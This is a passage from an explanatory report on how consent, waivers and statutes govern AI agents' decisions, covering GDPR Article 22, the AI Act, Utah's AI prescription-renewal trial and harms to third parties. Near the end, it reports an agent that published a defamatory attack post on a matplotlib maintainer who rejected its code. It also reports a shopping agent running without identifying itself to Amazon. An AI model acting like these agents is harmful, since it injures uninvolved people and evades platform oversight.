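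A company can't avoid the ban just by having an employee click "approve". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one made without meaningful human involvement, and guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities rule out token sign-offs. If employees check an agent's proposals as poorly as Anthropic's testers checked commands, their approval may not be enough. Mistakes can be expensive, since Rijo links an 825-million-euro fine on Uber to Article 22.

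A company may leave a significant decision about a person to a machine only if this is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Explicit consent requires the customer to expressly agree to a specific use of her data, so a click on "continue" is not enough. She must also know what she is agreeing to, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw as easily as she agreed. A customer who would lose her electricity by refusing has little real choice, which makes it hard for the electricity company to rely on consent. To do so safely, the company would probably have to keep an employee to decide the cases of people who refuse, which reduces the savings from using an agent.

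Even after she consents, the customer keeps at least the rights to have a person at the company intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision. These rights also apply when the company relies on the contract exception. Her consent therefore lets the machine decide first, but the company must have someone available afterwards. How much that helps depends on how fast the person acts, because a family without power needs help the same day, even if a deposit refund can wait until next month.

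A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as health records. If the company's agent takes into account that a customer runs a dialysis machine at home, the contract exception is not enough. The company needs either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### The attempt to loosen the ban

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One change would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. Another would have let companies use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

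The first change would have kept the three exceptions but given companies more room to argue, because courts usually read exceptions to a ban narrowly and the new text would have been a conditional permission. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

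The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, rejected the first change. Their first draft appeared to leave it out, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April 2026, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a second draft that kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions.

The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the second change in a weaker form, as a recital, which is a part of the preamble that guides courts but creates no rule. Under that recital, a company may automate a decision that a human could also take. If several automated methods would work equally well, it should use the least intrusive one.

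This could affect consent more than the dispute over the word "prohibition" does. On a narrow reading of the contract exception, the electricity company can't claim that it needs an agent to set deposits, because its clerks could do the work. It would have to ask its customers for consent. On the recital's reading, the company could use the contract exception even though clerks could do the work, as long as it showed that the deposit decision is necessary for the contract. It would then not need consent. The consent exception would remain in the law, but companies would have less reason to use it.

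None of these changes is law yet. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has its own. The proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament should settle its position in February. Until the two sides agree, Article 22 applies in its current form.

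The same package also addresses apps that keep asking for consent until the user gives in. Under the Council's text, a website would have to wait four months after a visitor refuses cookies before asking again. Rudl reports that Germany thought three months was enough and wanted exceptions that would let sites ask sooner.

The rule would cover only cookies, but a similar one could work for agents. In the earlier example, a bill-paying agent offered 48 times a year to stop asking, and the chance that the user would accept was 62%. With a limit of three offers a year, the chance would fall to about 6%.

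The Council rejected the Commission's stronger idea of requiring websites to respect a central setting, for example in the browser. For agents, the equivalent would be a single refusal that binds every app on someone's phone.

### Britain's opposite default

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. In most cases, companies may now leave significant decisions to a machine without meeting one of the three European exceptions. They still need an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as a legitimate business interest.

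The safeguards resemble the European ones. The company must tell the person about the decision, let her respond, and give her a way to contest it and have a human intervene. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

A company that bases a significant automated decision on sensitive data, such as someone's health records, still needs the person's explicit consent unless the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law.

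Customers in both Madrid and Manchester can ask for a human review if an electricity company's agent sets their deposit. In Madrid, the company needs an exception before it uses the agent, so a customer who does nothing may be protected. A customer in Manchester usually has to act after the decision. She can object in advance to the company's use of her data if the company relies on a legitimate interest, but it can continue if it has compelling grounds.

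The British rule is therefore closer to a weak opt-out regime. It is convenient when the automated decision is quick and usually right. But people tend to stay with defaults, as the evidence on pensions suggests, and those who don't contest a wrong deposit will pay it.

### Human oversight that nobody can waive

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to systems it calls high-risk, which include AI for sorting job applications, marking exams and judging people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays a household's bills would probably fall outside the list, but the electricity company's agent could be on it if it assesses customers' creditworthiness.

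Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

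The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Many households couldn't meet that standard, but an employer or a bank can.

Consent doesn't remove any of these duties. Even if a job applicant would prefer a machine to a tired recruiter, neither she nor the employer can waive the oversight requirement. This rule makes sense because the maker has to build oversight into the product before anyone uses it, and employers may use the same product to assess thousands of other applicants who would want a person watching.

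Article 14 requires oversight that fits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. An agent that asks for approval before consequential actions, level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, could probably comply. A level 5 agent with only an emergency off-switch probably couldn't, because its overseer must also be able to override or reverse its output.

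That flexibility matters because step-by-step approval may be unworkable. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in July 2026 that human oversight of every action an agent takes is unlikely to be practical, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). She also said regulators were considering market-wide safeguards, such as circuit breakers and kill switches that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused serious disruption. An individual trader's consent could not lift such a restriction, because the danger comes from many firms' agents doing the same thing at once.

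The oversight duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for those built into products such as machinery, but an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect in July (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), whereas the GDPR changes are still only proposed. A company can therefore sell a hiring agent today that does not allow the effective human oversight Article 14 will require, but Article 22 of the GDPR still applies if that agent rejects applicants by itself.

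### Consent to a test

The AI Act gives consent a role before a high-risk system goes on sale. Under Articles 60 and 61, a developer may test an unfinished system on people if a regulator has approved the test plan and the participants have given informed consent. The test may last up to six months and may be extended for up to another six.

The developer must first tell participants the purpose of the test, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. Their consent must be dated and recorded, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Police tests may go ahead without consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test, but these tests must not harm the people involved.

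This is close to the medical standard of informed consent, and far more than most approval prompts provide. Even with consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and the developer must be able to reverse the results. For example, a participant in a trial of the electricity company's agent could agree to let it propose her deposit, but her agreement wouldn't permit an irreversible disconnection.

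Once a high-risk system is on the market, the Act no longer requires consent from the people the system is used to assess, although the organisation using it must generally inform them. This makes more sense if consent is meant to partly make up for missing evidence than if it is meant to give people control. Test participants accept an uncertainty that the maker should have reduced before selling the system.

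The test rules combine a waiver with consent in a broad sense, since both the authorities and the individual must agree. Regulatory waivers, such as Utah's for prescription renewals, also require both agreements to suspend an existing rule.

### China's three kinds of decision

China has published a policy written specifically for AI agents. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued what Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls implementation guidelines. Their formal name is Implementation Opinions. A translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* shows that they divide decisions into three kinds:

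- decisions reserved for the user
- decisions the agent may take with the user's authorisation
- decisions the agent may take autonomously.

For every kind of decision, the agent must stay within what the user authorised. The user also keeps the right to know what the agent does and the final say over its autonomous actions.

The household's grant fits this scheme fairly well. The user could reserve changes to the list of payees for herself, require the agent to get her authorisation before paying a listed company, and leave it to sort invoices on its own. Her consent would matter only for the payments, because it couldn't transfer a reserved decision to the agent, and the agent wouldn't need it to sort invoices.

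The promise of a final say is harder to apply. Once the agent has sent 180 euros to the electricity company, the user can no longer decide whether it should. Either she can veto the payment beforehand, which makes it much like a decision that needs authorisation, or she can only stop the next one. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between the three kinds of decision but leave the details to later work.

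The Opinions also limit what a user can authorise. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide which uses are allowed and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mainly on companies' self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A user could let an office agent send emails for her, but her consent wouldn't allow a medical agent to do something the health regulator hadn't permitted.

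Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It also reports that many Chinese experts think fears of uncontrollable agents are based on the assumption that agents have unlimited resources and permissions, when people can restrict their computing power, credit and access. The household's spending caps are a restriction of this kind. The Opinions call for more research into permission management and behavioural controls.

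The Opinions are official policy, but they bind companies less directly than a statute would. Much of the text instructs officials to study, explore or encourage something. Firm duties would have to come from existing laws, decisions by sector regulators, or the mandatory standards that the Opinions support for healthcare, transport, media and public security.

New rules on AI ethics and human-like chatbots have followed the agent policy. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao, a lawyer, discusses them together with the policy, describes July 2026 as a milestone, and sees a shift from broad principles to more detailed rules based on risk. The ethics and chatbot rules address other problems, so they are unlikely to settle which decisions a user may hand to an agent.

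### Singapore's voluntary checkpoints

Singapore also has guidance specifically on AI agents, but leaves more decisions to the organisations that deploy them. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends restricting an agent's tools and access from the start, keeping named people accountable, testing and monitoring the agent, and telling users what it can do.

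It also recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's next step. These suit high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Users may tolerate different levels of risk, so an organisation may let them add their own checkpoints, for example for purchases above a certain amount.

In the bill-paying example, the company offering the agent might require approval for any new payee, and the user could add approval for bills over 100 euros. She could make the agent more cautious than the company requires, but only the company could remove its own approval requirement. Similarly, when an autonomy certificate is combined with a user's grant, the stricter limit applies.

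The framework is voluntary, so it isn't a default legal restriction. A company that ignores it is still subject to Singapore's ordinary laws. This approach lets companies set checkpoints to suit the task and lets the authority revise its advice without a new statute, but the companies most eager to remove approval prompts can ignore that advice.

### Restrictions that leave no choice to the user

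Several American proposals would give the user's consent no effect. One is the No Robot Bosses Act. A July 2026 headline in Simmons & Simmons' newsletter said the US "implements" the act, but the article described a bill that senators had only just introduced.

The bill would forbid employers to rely solely on automated systems for employment decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal. A person would have to meaningfully review consequential decisions before they took effect. Workers would get notice of the systems, access to information about them and a right of appeal to a human. Simmons & Simmons's summary of the bill doesn't list a right for workers to waive the review.

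A European job applicant can consent to a fully automated decision, at least if the consent is freely given. The American bill would not allow such consent, so no one would have to judge whether it was free. That is reasonable for employment, where someone who needs a job may agree to almost anything. But it would also prevent applicants from choosing an automated decision when it would be faster and fairer.

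The Senate bill went to committee on 18 June, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026) still listed it there in September. A House bill with the same name dates from December 2025 and also went to committee, according to LegiScan's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025). Employers therefore have no duties under either bill.

Illinois has already enacted a narrower ban. Its therapy law, described earlier, prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, even when the client agrees. Like the No Robot Bosses Act, it restricts how a professional or company may use a system that remains legal for other purposes.

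Two other bills in Congress would apply at an earlier stage, to the AI models themselves. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, described the act as one of three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Under such a rule, a household could still decide how much freedom to give its bill-paying agent, but only if the model behind the agent had been released lawfully. A customer's willingness to take the risk would not help a company get approval.

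Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. If Reason is right, the bill could ban some of the agents people now use, even if users carefully limit what those agents can do.

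These two bills treat the danger as extending beyond the user, so the user's consent can't make it acceptable. The government could approve a model under the MONITOR Act after evaluating it, but a company that wanted to build a system prohibited by the ban would need Congress to change the law.

The table gives the position in early December 2026, except where it states an earlier date.

| Rule | Default | Effect of consent | Status |
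|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decisions by machine alone | Explicit consent lifts the ban; the right to human intervention remains | In force; changes under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Most such decisions allowed, with safeguards | Mainly matters for sensitive data | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
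| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | No real-world test without an approved plan | Usually required, in addition to the regulator's approval | Enacted |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Three kinds of decision; regulators set permissible uses in sensitive sectors | Lets the agent take decisions that need authorisation | Official policy; details left to later rules |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Human approval at checkpoints the organisation chooses | Users may be able to add checkpoints | Voluntary |
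| Illinois therapy law | No independent therapeutic decisions by AI | None for those decisions; written consent allows some support uses | Enacted |
| No Robot Bosses Act | No employment decisions by machine alone | No waiver among the workers' rights described | Bill; in Senate committee in September |
| MONITOR Act | No release of an advanced model without government approval | None | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligent AI or listed precursors | None | Bill |

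## What has Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals shown?

When a patient has used up the refills on a prescription, the law normally requires a licensed prescriber to renew it. The patient's consent alone doesn't allow software to do so instead. Utah has agreed to lift this restriction for three companies: Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI. Doctronic was the first, and its AI renews prescriptions only for patients who ask, so each renewal depends on both the state's waiver and the patient's consent. The service went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*.

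Utah's trial tries to solve a real problem. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, notes that many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor, that doctors handle emailed renewal requests without pay, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. She thinks the trial deserves careful analysis and shouldn't be dismissed out of hand.

### What the state agreed not to enforce

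Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, a programme that temporarily relaxes particular rules for a named product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency responsible for the rule, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign any waiver. A waiver lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, and is mainly meant to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

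The *Regulatory Relief Process* of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists exemptions, capped penalties and "cure periods", which give a company time to fix a breach before it faces a penalty. Doctronic got an exemption in the agreement it signed with the office in October 2025. The licensing division promised not to act against the AI for unlicensed practice when it renews prescriptions. The division also waived some telehealth duties, and some conduct rules for the doctor whose name appears on a renewal. Without the waiver of those conduct rules, a doctor might have risked her licence by lending her name to decisions she hadn't made.

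The waiver leaves privacy law and patients' right to sue in place, and it can't override federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends partly on the agency not intervening, which Utah can't guarantee.

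The original list had 192 medicines, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug. The trial excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The AI may not start a new medicine or change a dose.

The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. The risk is lower than in most prescribing, but some of these patients still need blood tests.

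### What patients do and what they agree to

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years and has no refills left. Her request would go like this:

1. The site confirms that she is in Utah, and an outside service checks her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks her name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
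4. The AI asks whether the tablets are working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes her case to a doctor.

Doctronic must first tell the patient who it is, that she is dealing with AI, how it will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this notice and consent to take part, and she can ask for a human doctor at any point.

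This is far better than a prompt that reads "Allow this action?", but the required notice omits how often doctors disagree with the AI and whether a doctor will check her renewal before it goes out. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), a page for patients updated in July, said that a doctor doesn't need to approve each renewal, but at the time a doctor was approving every one. The mistake probably hurt nobody, because patients got more protection than the page described. It would matter more if patients still believed that a doctor checked every renewal after doctors had stopped.

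### From full review to spot checks

The agreement removes human review in stages:

| Phase | Patients covered | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, from August 2026, instead describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases. If each of the 1,000 patients made one request, doctors would review about 100 decisions instead of 1,000. The signed agreement is more reliable unless the office has amended this part of it. In April, the state also described a clinician reviewing phase-two renewals soon after the AI issued them.

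Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to leave phase one. The office now requires 250 in each group of medicines, and each group moves to the next phase separately. This is a clear improvement, because 250 safe renewals of blood-pressure tablets are little evidence of how the AI handles blood thinners.

Even so, 250 is a small number for finding rare errors. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1.2% of renewals, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be

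0.988^250 ≈ 5%

Even if no errors were found in phase one, the true error rate could therefore still be about one in 83. Phase two is the more informative test if doctors actually review every case.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the trial was still in phase one in August. The office says in its FAQ, which also covers trials announced in October, that moving to phase two still requires its approval, and it reports no such move. The first term was due to end in October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision. All the published results come from renewals that a doctor had to authorise, so there are none yet for unsupervised renewal.

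### The first five months

The state published its first results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both give percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
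| Recommended renewal (72%) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor (28%) | That was appropriate | 193 |
| | That was overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. If approval by either doctor counts, 97% of the renewals were appropriate.

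The 91% figure is fairer. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If someone had also rechecked the 655 approvals, some might have become disagreements. Still, the second doctor agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that doctors often disagree with each other about renewals. The office now expects companies to compare how often doctors disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with each other, which would be much more useful than either percentage.

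The choice between the 91% and 97% figures could determine when Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. For a newer trial of acne prescriptions, the office requires at least 95% agreement before the AI may act without that approval, a threshold Doctronic's system would meet only on the 97% figure. Doctronic's own trial agreement makes this rate a benchmark but doesn't specify a number.

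Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer wants the AI to succeed. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so if it failed to ask about dizziness, they might have had no way to notice. And people who approve a long run of mostly sound requests tend to get less careful, as the studies of coding agents and code review found.

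Agreement between doctors and the software also doesn't measure patients' health. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months in, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Because doctors authorised every renewal, that record reflects their work as well as the AI's. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

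The cases that the AI referred to doctors too readily may be the hardest to interpret. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state welcomed the caution and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. The state seems right, because an unnecessary referral takes some of a patient's time, whereas a wrong renewal could put the patient in hospital. A retuned system would also differ from the one the doctors reviewed. Mello warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

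Finally, the patients chose to take part, and the office admits it doesn't know how they differ from other people. They might be healthier than average, or they might be using the service because they have no regular doctor. This matters less while the service stays voluntary, as long as later volunteers resemble the first ones.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial to be suspended immediately. The board, most of whose members are doctors, complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service had launched. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose still suits the patient and whether the drug still works. Without this review, the board argued, patients could spend years on outdated treatment.

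The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that the trial therefore already met the standard of care. The state also promised the board a larger part in reviewing the data and future proposals.

The reply is a good argument against suspending phase one, but it doesn't address the board's main concern, which applies to the phases in which no doctor decides beforehand. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also raised this concern in May, objecting that human review in such trials becomes occasional instead of continuous.

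The office took the worry about lost contact with doctors more seriously in its May memorandum. It conceded that a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not the patient's latest kidney test or her doctor's notes. The office considered requiring access to the full record but decided against it. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude the people who most need the service.

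It recommended a softer rule, under which Doctronic would urge patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and would note the reason if they declined both. It proposed further safeguards for some riskier drugs, such as requiring patients on the blood thinner apixaban to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days.

Whether this is enough depends on what each patient would otherwise do. The woman in rural Utah may be safer with a renewal from software than with no tablets. But a patient may be worse off if she would otherwise have seen her doctor, who would have noticed that her blood pressure was now too low. The trial reduces that risk by limiting how many renewals a patient can get without seeing a clinician, but the published figures don't separate the two kinds of patient.

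### The small print and the outside checks

In its terms of service, Doctronic said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals are free, so a patient who had paid for nothing else would have been limited to $200 in damages. The state had agreed not to waive anyone's right to sue, but a patient who accepted Doctronic's terms could have appeared to give up much of that right.

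The office spotted the problem in May, about five months after the launch, and proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that its agreements bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and that companies must carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves. An advantage of combining consent with a waiver is that a regulator can remove an unfair term for every patient at once, but it has to read the terms before the first patient accepts them. The office now asks applicants for their customer agreements before it signs with them.

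Independent evaluation also came late. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study, which covered urgent care, not renewals of long-term medicines. By August the state had begun an independent review of the renewal data. In October it announced outside evaluators and a new group of trials (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

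### More waivers, in Utah and elsewhere

One of the new trials, Nolla Health's, goes further than Doctronic's by letting an AI write first prescriptions for acne creams, though not for pills or severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes alone for 500 more while doctors review its decisions daily, and after that they check a weekly sample. A wrong acne cream is usually easier to correct than a wrong heart drug, so this trial may be a better way to learn what happens when doctors supervise less closely. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal approval, which no state can waive.

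Other states can grant similar waivers. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said in January that Arizona and Texas had AI sandboxes and that Wyoming was preparing one. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. It also hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once Utah is satisfied that the system is safe.

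## What is owed to people who did not opt in?

Patients in Utah who ask an AI to renew a prescription take the tablets themselves, so most of the risk falls on people who agreed to it. Agents that send emails, publish posts or shop online also affect people who have not agreed to anything. The main objection to opt-in schemes is that a user's consent can justify a risk to herself, but not one that she passes on to somebody else.

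### Why consent covers only the person who gives it

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for her own good. This "harm principle" supports letting users opt in to risks that fall on themselves, such as a late fee on their own account. Mill extended this freedom to conduct involving other people if their consent is "free, voluntary, and undeceived". If other people could be harmed and haven't consented, the principle no longer protects the user's choice.

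An older legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria* ("no wrong is done to a person who consents"), has the same limit. A spectator who sits near the ice at a hockey match usually can't sue over a stray puck, because she knew the danger and went anyway. The maxim is no defence to a claim by a pedestrian hit outside the arena, because he never accepted that risk.

The objection can't mean that every risk to others needs their consent, because then nobody could drive a car. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a woman hit by a cricket ball in the road outside a ground lost her case in Britain's highest court, although she had not consented to the risk. Players had hit balls into the road only about six times in some thirty years, and the court found that the club had not been careless in accepting so small a risk.

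Third parties are therefore owed reasonable care, though not a veto. But small risks add up. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance each day of seriously harming a stranger, its user might reasonably ignore the risk. Ten million such agents would harm about ten strangers a day. Only the developer can see that total, which is a good reason to give it duties that individual users don't have.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

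Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a small improvement to the library's speed, and Shambaugh turned it down. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Willison (2026) reported on 12 February that the agent had responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh considers the 1,100-word post defamatory.

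It is unclear whether a person ordered the attack. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) used public records to show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published its post eight hours into that period. Someone then came forward anonymously as the operator, described the agent as a social experiment, and denied having ordered or read the post. When the agent reported a comment, the operator had usually told it something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and nobody can verify the operator's account.

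If that account is true, the agent was running at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and its operator read its blog to find out what it had done. The operator, who had opted in, ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. Shambaugh's main protection was an instruction to the agent not to be an asshole, which was in the same file as the instruction "Don't stand down".

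An approval prompt before each post might have prevented the attack, and Spain's data protection authority recommends one for anything an agent publishes. But the prompt would have gone to the operator, who kept the agent running for six days after the attack. An operator who wanted a fight could simply have approved the post, so a user's settings protect a third party only if the user cares what happens to that person.

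Shambaugh was better prepared than most people would be, because he knew the author was an AI agent and had time to publish a reply the same day. He expects the next thousand targets to be less prepared, and wants rules that identify agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable.

### Platforms that turn agents away

An online shop may also object to an agent that its customer has authorised. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon refused permission before Comet's release, and Perplexity declined to let its agent be identified. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, accused Perplexity of intruding covertly and demanded that it stop.

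Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ruled that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if its users had given theirs, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

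On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On that view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute, had filed briefs against that interpretation. On 10 September the court rejected a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

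The ruling doesn't give customers a right to send an agent wherever they have an account. The judges left other legal claims open, and a footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, saying in a notice that unauthorised agents break the terms its customers have accepted. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That accusation could matter because the judges confined their decision to the evidence in front of them.

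Amazon has raised security complaints about Muse, saying the agent doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also has a commercial complaint, that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app sells the restaurant's food to the public, whereas a shopping agent acts for a customer who already has an account.

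Users seem to owe it to platforms to identify their agents, because doing so is a small burden and helps a platform tell a customer's agent from an attacker's. A platform's right to refuse an agent should depend on what alternatives the user has. A shopper can go elsewhere if Amazon rejects her agent, but a household can't change its water company. Zhang and Xu's delegation rights, described earlier, would give users some protection against such refusals.

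The "tool" reasoning also creates legal risk for users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for them. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon could pursue her for breaking its terms. Someone whose agent visits fifty sites in an afternoon could break the terms of several without having read any. Goldman adds that a developer that does enough behind the scenes might become legally responsible itself, but no court has decided how much is enough.

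### People who opt in because their rivals have

Some people agree to use an agent only because a competitor already has one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control of its future through many such decisions, without a sudden takeover or a hostile AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, that need weakens. Organisations that keep humans in charge out of caution fall behind those that don't, so each organisation has a reason to hand a little more control to AI.

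Two rival accounting firms can show how the pressure works. Each decides whether its staff must approve what its agents do. The invented figures below are one firm's yearly profit, in thousands of euros:

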